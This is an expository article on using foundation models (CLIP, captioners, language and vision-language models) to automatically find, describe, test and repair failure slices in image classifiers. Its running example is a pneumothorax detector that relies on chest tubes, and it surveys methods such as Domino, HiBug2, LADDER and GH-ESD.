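# Automated discovery and repair of classifier failure modes using foundation models

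## What a classifier failure mode is and how an automated pipeline handles one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into a fixed set of classes. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of input on which the classifier makes errors far more often than it does on average. Since 2022, researchers have built automated pipelines that look for failure modes, describe them in words, test the descriptions on data and then change the classifier. Large pretrained models do much of the searching and describing, which previously required an expert to look through misclassified images.

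Chest radiology provides a well-documented example. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly insert a chest tube to let it out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a reproduction of CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumothorax and other conditions, on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no visible chest tube. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a tube, and compared the network's AUC on the two groups. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a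 perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 over all cases, 0.94 for those with a tube, and 0.77 for those without.

This is dangerous because doctors insert the tube after they find the collapsed lung. The network therefore did best on patients already under treatment and worst on those whose pneumothorax could still kill them. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a tube, the overall figure of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on the safer group, and a regulator who saw only that figure would have had no warning of the weakness. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same weakness on other data, where CheXNet did poorly on pneumothorax cases without tubes and notably better as the share of cases with tubes rose.

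### Error slices and how to measure them

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest sum. In symbols, f(x) = g(Φ(x)), where Φ is the feature extractor and g is the final layer. A fault can lie in either part. If the vector records both the tube and the edge of the collapsed lung, and the final layer only gives the tube too much weight, new weights may fix the problem. If the vector doesn't record the lung edge at all, new weights won't help, and somebody has to retrain the extractor as well.

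An error slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable property and on which the classifier does clearly worse than on its class as a whole. The shared property matters as much as the errors do. Any pile of misclassified images has a high error rate, but only a pile with something in common tells an engineer what to collect or change. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, put a number on "clearly worse". Let D be all the test examples whose true class is, say, pneumothorax, and let S be the part of D that has the property. The performance gap is

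$$\text{Gap}(S) = \text{Accuracy}(D) - \text{Accuracy}(S)$$

and the claim that the classifier fails on S counts as correct when the gap exceeds a threshold. Johnson and colleagues give 20 percentage points as an example, while Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use 10. Other researchers, among them Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, compare examples that have the property with examples of the same class that lack it, which gives a larger number for the same failure. If S makes up a share p of the class, the gap as defined above equals (1 − p) times the difference between accuracy on the rest of the class and accuracy on S. A slice that covers half its class and lies 20 points below the other half therefore has a gap of only 10, because it has dragged the class average down with it.

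Invented counts for a pneumothorax classifier show how little of this an average reveals.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube visible | 160 | 156 | 97.5% |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No collapse, tube visible | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| No collapse, no tube | 780 | 760 | 97.4% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier is right on 95% of the images but misses half of the untreated patients. It identifies 176 of the 200 collapsed lungs, or 88%, so the performance gap for the untreated slice is 38 points. If it had missed all forty untreated patients, its overall accuracy would still have been 93%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, alongside the average. Here, WGA is 50%.

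Trained classifiers do behave like this. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a necktie detector on celebrity photographs they selected so that eyeglasses and neckties tended to appear together. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses.

The necktie detector and the X-ray network failed because each relied on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Such a link can make a classifier much more accurate on its training data. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede et al., 2025) used 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them showing a pneumothorax. A tube was visible in 74% of the pneumothorax images and in 11% of the others. A rule that predicted a pneumothorax when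 a tube was visible, and none otherwise, would be right for 81% of the images.

Slices can also arise because a kind of image is rare in the training data, its labels are often wrong, or the signs that matter are faint. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example of the last cause in a hip-fracture detector, which caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Ordinary testing seldom exposes a spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often contain the same correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high until the classifier meets a new environment. WGA would reveal the failure, but computing it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Several popular repair methods need the same group labels, and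 Delzer and Bender found this a serious obstacle in practice, since labelling by hand is often infeasible. In the X-ray case, a radiologist had to notice the tubes and then mark the test cases that showed them. An automated pipeline has to do both jobs efficiently enough to repeat them for many properties.

### The frozen models and their jobs

These pipelines use foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The pipelines keep the foundation models' weights frozen and change only the classifier under examination.

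These pipelines commonly use five kinds of frozen model. A joint image-text embedding, of which CLIP is the best known, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to place a picture and its caption close together in one vector space. The similarity between an image vector and a sentence vector serves as a matching score, which measures how well the image fits the description. A program can use this score to rank thousands of X-rays against the phrase "a chest tube is visible", or to rank thousands of phrases against a group of X-rays. A captioner writes a sentence about each image, which turns a folder of pictures into searchable text. A language model takes such text, along with radiology reports or file metadata where they exist, and writes failure hypotheses, which are statements of where the classifier fails that are precise enough to test. It can do this without any image input.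 A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so it can handle direct questions such as whether an X-ray shows a tube. An image generator makes pictures from a description and can supply cases that the dataset lacks.

*Socratic Models* (2022) proposed combining foundation models through language, without additional training. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) applied a similar approach to classifier failures. A captioner described misclassified images, and a generator produced more images from each description to test whether the classifier failed on those too. Wiles and colleagues valued the approach because web-scale training gives the models broad coverage, and because even non-experts can read and question a failure described in words.

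A frozen model is almost the only option for finding a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Training a detector for X-rays without tubes requires X-rays with tube labels, and if somebody had those labels, the slice would not be hidden. A frozen model also stays the same before and after a repair, so a change in the measured gap cannot come from a change in the measuring tool.

The main worry is that these auxiliary models have no connection to the classifier's internal workings. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that their explanations may be inaccurate or biased and may not reflect the classifier's internal logic. In radiology, Li and colleagues built pneumothorax classifiers on image encoders from eight foundation models, six of them medical, and their subgroup analysis showed the encoders using chest tubes as a shortcut. This gives the worry some support, since it shows that a frozen model can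 share the weakness it is supposed to uncover. People still need to check some of its output against their own labels.

### From hypothesis to repaired classifier

The work falls into five steps, and each hands its result to the next.

| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The classifier's successes and errors, with captions, reports, tags or metadata | Failure hypotheses in words |
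| Match | A hypothesis and a pool of labelled examples | A matching score for each example, and the set that fits |
| Test | The fitting examples and the classifier's answers on them | A performance gap, and a verdict on the hypothesis |
| Repair | A supported hypothesis and examples with and without the property | A changed classifier |
| Recheck | The old and new classifiers, and unseen data | A decision to release, reject or start again |

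In the X-ray example, a language model reads sentences from radiology reports that fit the collapsed lungs the classifier caught better than those it missed. Many of these sentences mention tubes, so the model proposes that the classifier misses a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) when no tube is visible. The matching step uses a joint embedding to score each pneumothorax X-ray for the presence of a tube, and the low scorers form the candidate slice. The testing step measures the performance gap on that slice. A gap alone does not establish the cause, since X-rays without a tube may differ in other ways (they may come from other wards, for instance). A stricter test edits the tube in or out of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. The repair step can use pseudo-labels, which are assigned by a model instead of a person, to assemble equal numbers of images with and without tubes and retrain the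 final layer on them.

A wrong hypothesis that passes the test is expensive. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that believes its self-driving car's vision model misses stop signs in snow. The company might pay for extra field tests in snowy regions or delay the roll-out there. If the model does just as well in snow, that money would have been better spent elsewhere, and the attempted fix may make the model worse on another group. A pipeline that tries a hundred hypotheses will also turn up some that look convincing by chance. Careful designs therefore separate exploration data, used to find hypotheses and repairs, from confirmation data, which stay unseen until the final test.

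The recheck also has to look for regressions, which are cases or groups that the classifier got right before the repair and gets wrong after it. It should also measure groups that nobody set out to repair. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pneumothorax classifier. The hypothesis came from clinicians, whose knowledge of the tube problem guided a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs its own programs) as it reworked the classifier. A partial correlation measuring reliance on tubes fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and AUC on images without tubes improved in every cohort. The agent's guidance for users gives a sensitivity (the share of true cases the classifier catches) of 68% on images without a tube and 55% on patients who already have one. It is far better for the classifier to be weaker on patients who already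 have a tube, but whoever releases it needs to know about that weakness.

### How the methods developed

The first automated methods grouped the errors and left people to name the groups. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a simple clustering algorithm to the X-ray network's own features, with encouraging results. Tubes appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) moved the clustering into a joint image-text embedding so that it could describe each group automatically. It also scored methods by precision at 10, the share of a method's ten top-ranked examples for a slice that belong to the true slice. However, the groups were not always coherent, and *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as the kind of description that could result. According to *PRIME*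 (2023), one reason is that distance in an embedding can be a misleading guide to similarity of meaning. Both PRIME and HiBug2 instead tag the images first, with properties such as the background, and then search combinations of tags for low accuracy. Every slice has a name from the start, but the search can find only what the tags cover, and the number of combinations grows very fast.

Language models made pipelines less dependent on a fixed list of tags. LADDER uses one to generate hypotheses from sentences associated with the classifier's successes, and *GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with tasks such as object detection, adds a VLM that checks each hypothesis against regions of the image. In the agents that followed, a language model also chooses and runs the experiments. The agent in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025)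 simulates changes in lighting or equipment and recommends how to retrain a medical classifier. The one in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) generates and edits images to test its own hypotheses and revises those that fail. Some of the earlier systems, including LADDER and HiBug2, also repaired the classifier, but many only produced a list of slices. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) combined diagnosis and repair under one release rule, which requires a repair to beat the unchanged model on the same cases without unacceptable harm elsewhere. However, the paper applied this approach to language, vision-language and audio-language models instead of conventional image classifiers.

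## Proposing failure hypotheses from errors, captions and attributes

Pipelines propose failure hypotheses in three main ways. Some group the errors and then describe the groups. Others tag every image and then search the tags. A third kind, which includes LADDER, gives a language model text about the task or the images and asks it what might be going wrong.

### Grouping the errors, then describing them

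Domino, developed by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three stages: embed, slice and describe. The first stage embeds every image in a validation set with the image encoder of a joint image-text model. The team used CLIP for photographs, and similar models trained on medical data for chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Domino needs only the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can also use it on a model available only through an API.

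The second stage fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several hidden groups and estimates how likely each example is to belong to each group. An ordinary mixture model would use only the image vectors, and would return sets of similar pictures whether or not the classifier failed on them. In Domino, each group also has its own mix of true labels and predictions. Let z be an image's vector, y its true label and ŷ the classifier's prediction. The fit looks for the k groups that maximise

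$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where P(S_j) is the share of the data in group j, and the other three factors measure how well an image's vector, label and prediction fit that group. The algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two operations. It assigns each image to the groups in proportion to how well it fits them, then recalculates each group's statistics from its members. For the pneumothorax classifier, a successful run would produce a group with the true label "pneumothorax", the prediction "no pneumothorax", and vectors from the region where X-rays without tubes lie.

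The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. If γ is zero, the model groups pictures by appearance alone. A high value makes each group uniform in its errors, but the pictures in it may have little else in common.

The describing stage starts from a large list of candidate phrases. Domino averages the image vectors in a group, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text vector has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed pneumothoraces would probably just be "pneumothorax". In tests on photographs where the true slice was known, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the kind of slice.

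A simpler method draws a single boundary between errors and correct cases. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each class. The SVM finds the flat boundary that best separates the CLIP vectors of held-out images that the original classifier got right from those of images it got wrong. The vector w at right angles to this boundary is the failure direction. Images far along it on one side resemble the typical errors, and those far along the other side resemble the typical successes.

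Because CLIP places sentences in the same space, the failure direction can also rank captions. Jain and colleagues start with a reference caption r that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They rank each specific caption by

$$\text{score}(c) = w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

so that only the added detail counts. The lowest scores belong to the captions that best describe the hard images. The SVM also gives a measure of how consistent the failure is. If it can predict the classifier's errors on images it wasn't trained on, the errors share something visible in CLIP space. If it can't, there may be no describable failure to find. When the team trained age classifiers on celebrity faces with a planted link between age and gender, the SVM's accuracy rose with the strength of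 the link.

In one of these experiments, older women and younger men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVM flagged as likely errors. The captioning also did well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in twenty broad categories with five kinds of object in each. The team removed most examples of one kind from each category, and the top-ranked caption named the depleted kind in 80% of the categories. This was an easy test, however, because the candidate captions for each category covered only its five kinds and so always included the right answer.

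Both teams chose CLIP over the classifier's own features. Jain and colleagues explain that a network can memorise the few older women in its training set and then give them quite different vectors from the older women in the test set. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, with photographs and trained classifiers, using the classifier's own features instead of CLIP lowered precision at 10 by nearly 15 points. The drop was much smaller when a spurious correlation caused the failure. This makes sense, since a classifier that relies on a chest tube must encode the tube in its features.

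The main advantage of grouping errors before describing them is that nobody has to guess the relevant property in advance. This order also leads to incoherent descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". Chen and colleagues blame entangled embeddings, in which a single distance mixes colour, pose, background and other properties, so neighbouring images need not share any one property that matters to the task. The describing stage makes this worse because it always returns the best-scoring phrase, even when no phrase on its list fits. A phrase can score best by matching part of an average embedding that corresponds to no actual image. Other descriptions are coherent but don't help an engineer work out what to fix. For a delivery van in a detection task, for example, Domino produced "van" and "delivery".

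Jain and colleagues' linear boundary is less prone to this because it can capture only simple patterns, but it finds only the most prominent failure in each class. If a classifier misses both white cats on grass and cats behind fences, the method may not find the smaller of the two failures.

### Tagging every image, then searching

Chen and colleagues' HiBug2 describes the images before it groups them. Each attribute, such as "object pose", has possible values called tags, such as "standing" or "lying down". A slice is a combination of tags, for example white, sitting and indoors.

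To choose the attributes, the team interviewed engineers and examined common errors, and concluded that errors come either from the data (rare cases, spurious correlations) or from the difficulty of the task (hidden or tiny objects, poor resolution). They ask for attributes of three types:

- **Main object:** shape, colour, pose, damage, how much of it is visible.
- **Background:** surroundings, clutter, other objects that could distract the classifier.
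- **Global:** sharpness, noise, lighting, camera angle.

Earlier systems concentrated on the main object, and so had no way of noticing that a detector fails in cluttered scenes.

GPT, OpenAI's family of multimodal models, proposes the attributes in two ways. To find problems in the data, the program shows it many pairs of images from the dataset and asks for attributes on which they differ. To find difficulties in the task, the program asks which attributes could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then drafts a list of tags for each attribute and extends the list after looking at a sample of validation images. Once the list is final, GPT tags the whole dataset, giving each image one tag per attribute, with "not visible" as an option. Finalizing the list first prevents a problem that Chen and colleagues found in their earlier system, HiBug, where the tags for age included "young",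 "teens" and "12". Similar people ended up in different slices, which made each slice smaller and its measured accuracy less reliable.

The next problem is the number of combinations. With n attributes and up to m tags for each, there are up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \binom{n}{i} m^{i}$$

slices that use at most k attributes. Thirty attributes with five tags each give about half a million three-tag slices and 17 million four-tag slices, and a naive program would compare every one of them with every image.

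HiBug2 searches breadth-first, checking all single tags, then all pairs, then all triples. At each level it discards any slice with fewer than ten images, along with every slice made by adding tags to it. This never discards a slice that is large enough, because adding a tag can't increase the number of images. Accuracy, however, can rise or fall when a tag is added. Suppose a classifier is right on 85 of 100 white bears, but on only 3 of the 15 that are sitting. A search that dropped "white" because 85% accuracy seemed acceptable would miss "white, sitting", where accuracy is 20%. The program therefore has to keep every slice that is large enough and can judge accuracy only at the end.

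A second shortcut builds each level only from the slices kept at the previous one. "White, sitting" and "white, indoors" differ in one tag, so they can combine into "white, sitting, indoors". The program skips triples whose component pairs were too rare. After the search, it removes any slice with higher accuracy than the broader slice it came from, since the added tag evidently doesn't describe the problem.

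For slices of four attributes, this search ran 510 times as fast as brute force and seven times as fast as a breadth-first search without the shortcuts. The speedup affects only a small part of HiBug2's running time, because tagging takes over 95% of it. Chen and colleagues estimate about 30 minutes for 10,000 images with 50 queries running in parallel. The tagging and the search happen once per dataset, and each further classifier takes only seconds.

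An exhaustive search can find failures that people would not think to look for. One attribute recorded whether a man-made object was visible, which seems irrelevant to telling bears apart. Yet the search found that BLIP, a public image-text model, tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture included such an object, for example a zoo's iron fence.

The drawback is a very long list of slices. On just five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for one classifier, and on a body-pose task it reported 11,357 for the smallest model. Many of these overlap, and some must be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call a slice an error slice when its accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall accuracy. For a classifier that is right 78% of the time, a random set of ten images would qualify about 5% of the time. They also argue that occasional tagging errors hardly change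 a slice's average. That is reasonable for a slice of several hundred images, but in a slice of ten, two wrongly tagged images can shift the accuracy by 20 points.

HiBug2 also proposes slices that the validation set has too few images to reveal. One method replaces a tag in a known error slice with the closest alternative in CLIP's text space. Another asks GPT for difficult combinations without telling it about the classifier's errors. On the slices from tag substitution, performance was below the overall level by 7.6% for image classification, 34.5% for pose estimation and 64.6% for object detection. On GPT's slices, it was below by 18.4%, 27.2% and 18.0%. Starting from known errors therefore produced harder slices for pose estimation and object detection, but GPT's slices were harder for image classification.

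Captions are an easier source of tags. Bias-to-Text (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extracts keywords from captions and compares each keyword with the misclassified images in CLIP space. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, "bamboo" scores highly in a bird dataset because many misclassified waterbirds appear in front of it. *GH-ESD* places this method among the tag-first approaches, along with Classifier-to-Bias (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), which aims to detect a classifier's biases automatically and without supervision.

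### Giving the evidence to a language model

A keyword or tag can record that two objects are present but not how they relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues made a dataset to show this. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs, and in 95% of the training images for one class they put the yellow box to the left of the red one. A classifier trained on these images learned to rely on the arrangement, which tags would miss because both boxes appear in every image. LADDER's first hypothesis was that the classifier relied on the boxes' relative position, aided by captions that described where the boxes were.

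LADDER reaches such hypotheses through text, and the language model never sees an image. The procedure begins with the classifier's feature vectors, which lie in a different space from CLIP's. To connect the two, Ghosh and colleagues learn a linear projection π that turns the classifier's vector for an image, Φ(x), into an approximation of the joint embedding's vector for the same image, Ψ(x). They choose the matrix W and offset b that minimise the average squared error over the n training images:

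$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \left\lVert W^{\top}\Phi(x) + b - \Psi(x) \right\rVert^{2}$$

For each class, they then take the average projected vector of the images that the classifier got right, and subtract the average for those it got wrong:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{correct}}\, \pi(\Phi(x)) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\, \pi(\Phi(x))$$

Properties that both sets share, such as the collapsed lung itself, largely cancel out, so Δ points toward properties common in the successes and missing from the errors. LADDER computes the dot product of Δ with the text vector of every sentence in a collection and keeps the highest-scoring sentences, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images.

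The sentences need not describe the images under test. For photographs, Ghosh and colleagues generated captions with BLIP. For public chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they took sentences from radiology reports in another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. For mammograms, they used sentences that an earlier project had composed from templates with a radiologist's help. Several of the sentences retrieved for pneumothorax mentioned chest tubes or earlier drainage.

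The retrieved sentences go into a fixed prompt template, along with the task, the type of image, an explanation of how the sentences were selected, and a request for attributes that recur in them and might affect the classifier. The output must be two Python dictionaries. The first lists hypotheses, each stating that the classifier is biased toward some attribute. The second gives five sentences for each hypothesis that describe the attribute in different settings. The next step uses these sentences to find matching images. Ghosh and colleagues kept dataset names out of the prompt, and also words such as "water", "tube" and "background" that would have revealed the answer.

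For landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, GPT-4o returned five attributes: a bamboo forest, the colour yellow, perching on a branch, being in flight, and perching on top of a tree. The test sentences for the bamboo forest included "A bird perched in a dense bamboo forest". For pneumothorax, the hypotheses included chest tubes, the size of the collapse, and loculated pneumothorax, in which the air is trapped in separate pockets. A general list of image tags probably wouldn't include loculated pneumothorax.

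When LADDER divided the pneumothorax cases by matching score, the classifier's accuracy was about 98% on cases with tubes and 31% on cases without. The 31% figure depends on which images the score selects. On patients whose annotations recorded no tube, the unrepaired classifier reached 60.3%. The hypothesis that the classifier does worse without tubes was right, but the automatic slice seems to have exaggerated the failure.

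Unlike Domino and Jain and colleagues' method, LADDER uses the classifier's own features. This keeps the search close to what the classifier has learned, which matters because outside models may not reflect its internal logic. Eyuboglu and colleagues' evidence suggests that this approach should suit spurious correlations better than rare or mislabelled groups, and spurious correlations dominate the datasets on which Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER. The projection also can't restore information that the feature extractor discarded, so if the classifier fails because its features omit the edge of the lung, Δ may contain little trace of the cause.

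LADDER can also work from metadata, the recorded facts about a patient or an image file. For a breast-cancer classifier, Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model a dictionary for each correctly classified cancer patient, listing age, breast density, implants, the angle of the image, the machine and how the file encodes brightness. The model proposed attributes that recurred among these patients, and the team tested these against the recorded values. Accuracy was 19.5 points higher for patients aged 70 and over than for the rest, and differed by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness. The test is essential because the prompt contains only successes. If most cancer patients in the data are old, old age will recur among the successes even if it has no effect on accuracy.

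The language model adds little to the cost. Ghosh and colleagues put its cost at about $28 for all the classifiers in their experiments. A single round with four language models cost $3.05, including $2.51 for GPT-4o and $0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. The calls are cheap because they contain only text. Producing that text is a separate cost, and Ghosh and colleagues describe GPT-4o as an expensive captioner.

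### Prior knowledge and evidence from the data

LADDER's language model works from evidence about a particular classifier. A language model can also use general knowledge to guess where classifiers tend to fail. *GH-ESD* measured how much each source contributes in object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them.

The first source of hypotheses is prior knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short description of the task and lists reasons a vision model might fail at it, covering the object, its surroundings, the image quality and the camera. It attaches prompts to each reason and labels each prompt as specific or broad. Specific prompts, such as "a white cat", can be used immediately as hypotheses, while broad ones, such as "cat colors", name attributes to investigate in the data.

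The second source starts with the broad prompts. A VLM describes regions from a sample of images, focusing on one attribute, such as what is hiding a bicycle. A language model extracts the attribute's values from these descriptions ("by person", "by car"), merges duplicates and sorts the values into categories. It then rewrites each value as a full phrase without adding to its meaning.

On a benchmark of 21 expert-defined detection failures, the hypotheses from prior knowledge alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, and those from the data alone reached 0.21. Together they reached 0.73. Only 14% of the patterns found from the two sources overlapped, so the data supplied failures that the language model had not proposed. The two sources are not independent, though, because the language model chose the attributes that the VLM looked for.

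The advantage of prior knowledge may be smaller for classifiers. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of slices across models and found an average overlap of 86% among four object detectors, but only 31% among three image classifiers. Detectors seem to fail on the same intrinsically hard cases, and a language model can guess these without seeing any data. Classifier failures are more often due to peculiarities in each model's own training data. The benchmark also somewhat favours general knowledge, because three experts chose its patterns from the pooled errors of several models.

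Full sentences have a clear advantage over tags in this setting. The 102 slices from *GH-ESD* covered 90% of the experts' failures, while HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations covered 71%. Failures such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or a dumpster that looks like a truck are hard to express as separate tags. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro again matched the slices to the experts' list, and it may have been biased toward its own phrasing.

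The task description in a prompt can also contain hints. For Waterbirds, the *GH-ESD* prompt included the fact that the dataset's makers had cut birds out of photographs and placed them on different backgrounds. For NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied settings, it listed all six settings. Someone auditing a new classifier may know such facts and should use them, but they make *GH-ESD*'s test of discovery much easier than LADDER's, whose prompt contained no such hints.

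### How much the captioner and language model matter

Ghosh and colleagues repeated the whole LADDER procedure with four captioners and compared worst-group accuracy after repair. This comparison measures the quality of the hypotheses only indirectly, but a repair aimed at the wrong attribute should improve accuracy less.

| Captioner | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA (blond hair) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
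| BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o scored highest on both datasets, beating the runner-up by 1.3 and 1.1 points. The paper's appendix instead lists its scores as 94.5% and 91.9%, and describes ClipCap as the weakest throughout, which contradicts the Waterbirds column. GPT-4o leads in both versions, but the order of the other three is uncertain.

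The source of the text matters more for medical images than for photographs. Ghosh and colleagues tried replacing retrieved sentences with a VLM's descriptions of the correctly classified images. This worked about as well for photographs. For chest X-rays, sentences from real radiology reports worked better than the output of two specialised models, cheXagent and RaDialog.

The choice of language model made less difference. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B emphasised different attributes, but all four named oceans and boats for waterbirds. Ghosh and colleagues did not run Claude on the NIH chest X-rays, but the other three all named chest tubes for pneumothorax. WGA after repair was almost the same for all four on photographs, but GPT-4o and Gemini were ahead on medical images. *GH-ESD* also found little difference between language models on NICO++, where precision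 at 10 was 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of these failures would not surprise a well-read person who had seen the evidence. The gap between language models could be wider on stranger failures.

### How proposals go wrong

A method that works from text can't propose a failure that the text never mentions. LADDER's mammogram sentences came from templates covering masses, calcifications, breast density and a few other findings. The templates didn't cover the patient's age or the file's brightness encoding, so the gaps related to both emerged only when the team supplied metadata. Jain and colleagues found a similar case in chest X-rays, where their SVM flagged blurred, dim images of patients without fluid around the lungs. The SVM found this pattern, but the researchers had to connect it to its likely cause, the direction of the X-ray beam. Front-to-back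 images are usually less clear and are common for patients too ill to stand. These images made up 38% of the class but 60% of the flagged images.

A chest X-ray caption is unlikely to list absent devices, so the words used for the missed patients may not reveal that they all lack a tube. LADDER avoids this problem by looking for properties of the successes, where reports do mention the tube. It is less suited to finding failures caused by something present, such as the fence in front of the black bears. Bias-to-Text is better suited to those because it looks for words associated with the misclassified images, but it may miss failures caused by an absent object. Looking for properties of both the successes and the errors would cover both kinds of failure with little extra work.

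Retrieval can also make a hypothesis too narrow. Nearly all the sentences that Ghosh and colleagues show for landbirds mention a bamboo forest, so the language model proposed bamboo. The classifier's shortcut, however, was land backgrounds in general. An engineer who took the hypothesis literally would collect images of landbirds without bamboo and might not fix the wider problem.

Other proposals sound sensible, but the data don't support them. *GH-ESD* suggested that a detector would fail on very distant cars, but the detector's errors showed no consistent trend as images matched that description more closely. Another suggestion, cars heavily hidden by trees, had too few examples to test. Some proposals are implausible. Ghosh and colleagues' results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, list "yellow flower" and "black ant" among the biases of a classifier for horizontal bars.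 The accuracies nearly match those listed for the ant class, so this may be a copying mistake, which someone would have to read the list to catch.

Failures are hardest to catch when the proposing model and the classifier share a weakness. If CLIP barely distinguishes two kinds of image, Domino will put them in the same group and no caption score will separate them. A classifier built on CLIP is likely to confuse the same images. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, ask whether embeddings trained on web data make failures on underrepresented groups less likely to surface. Changing the language model won't recover a distinction the embedding has lost, but metadata can help because it doesn't pass through an image encoder.

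Experts can also help, depending on when they are involved. Ghosh and colleagues keep them out of the discovery stage to avoid introducing their biases, then ask them to validate the hypotheses before any repair. This review can remove bad hypotheses but is poorly suited to finding missing ones. It therefore makes sense to collect the experts' own suggestions before they see the machine's list, and to test both lists on the same data.

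## Deciding which examples fit a hypothesis

Testing whether a classifier misses collapsed lungs when no chest tube is visible requires first deciding which X-rays show no tube. Pipelines do this using embedding similarity, a VLM's answers, fixed tags or people. All four methods make mistakes. Most of these mistakes make a real failure look smaller, but some suggest a failure where there is none.

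### Four kinds of matcher

LADDER uses an embedding similarity. For each hypothesis H, Ghosh and colleagues average the text vectors of its five test sentences into one vector t_H and compare it with the image's projected feature vector:

$$s_H(x) = \pi(\Phi(x)) \cdot t_H$$

Images of the class that score below a cut-off form the slice without the attribute. When LADDER later labels every image, it converts the score to a probability with the logistic function and marks the attribute as present above 0.5, which is equivalent to a cut-off of zero on the score. CLIP's training only compares similarities with each other, so zero is an arbitrary border between "tube" and "no tube". Choosing a good cut-off requires some labelled examples of each.

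*GH-ESD* asks a VLM whether the image fits the hypothesis. Before a VLM answers, it computes a number called a logit for every word it might output next. The matching score uses the logits for "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 0.88. The default cut-off is 0.5, but the best value varies between VLMs. Asking the VLM to write a score worked much worse. On part of the benchmark, average precision was 0.47 with the yes/no logits, 0.23 with written numbers, and 0.18 when the VLM could also answer "not sure".

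On NICO++, *GH-ESD* compared two VLMs with SigLIP, a joint embedding similar to CLIP.

| Matcher | Precision at 10 | Time per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds, once the embeddings exist |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

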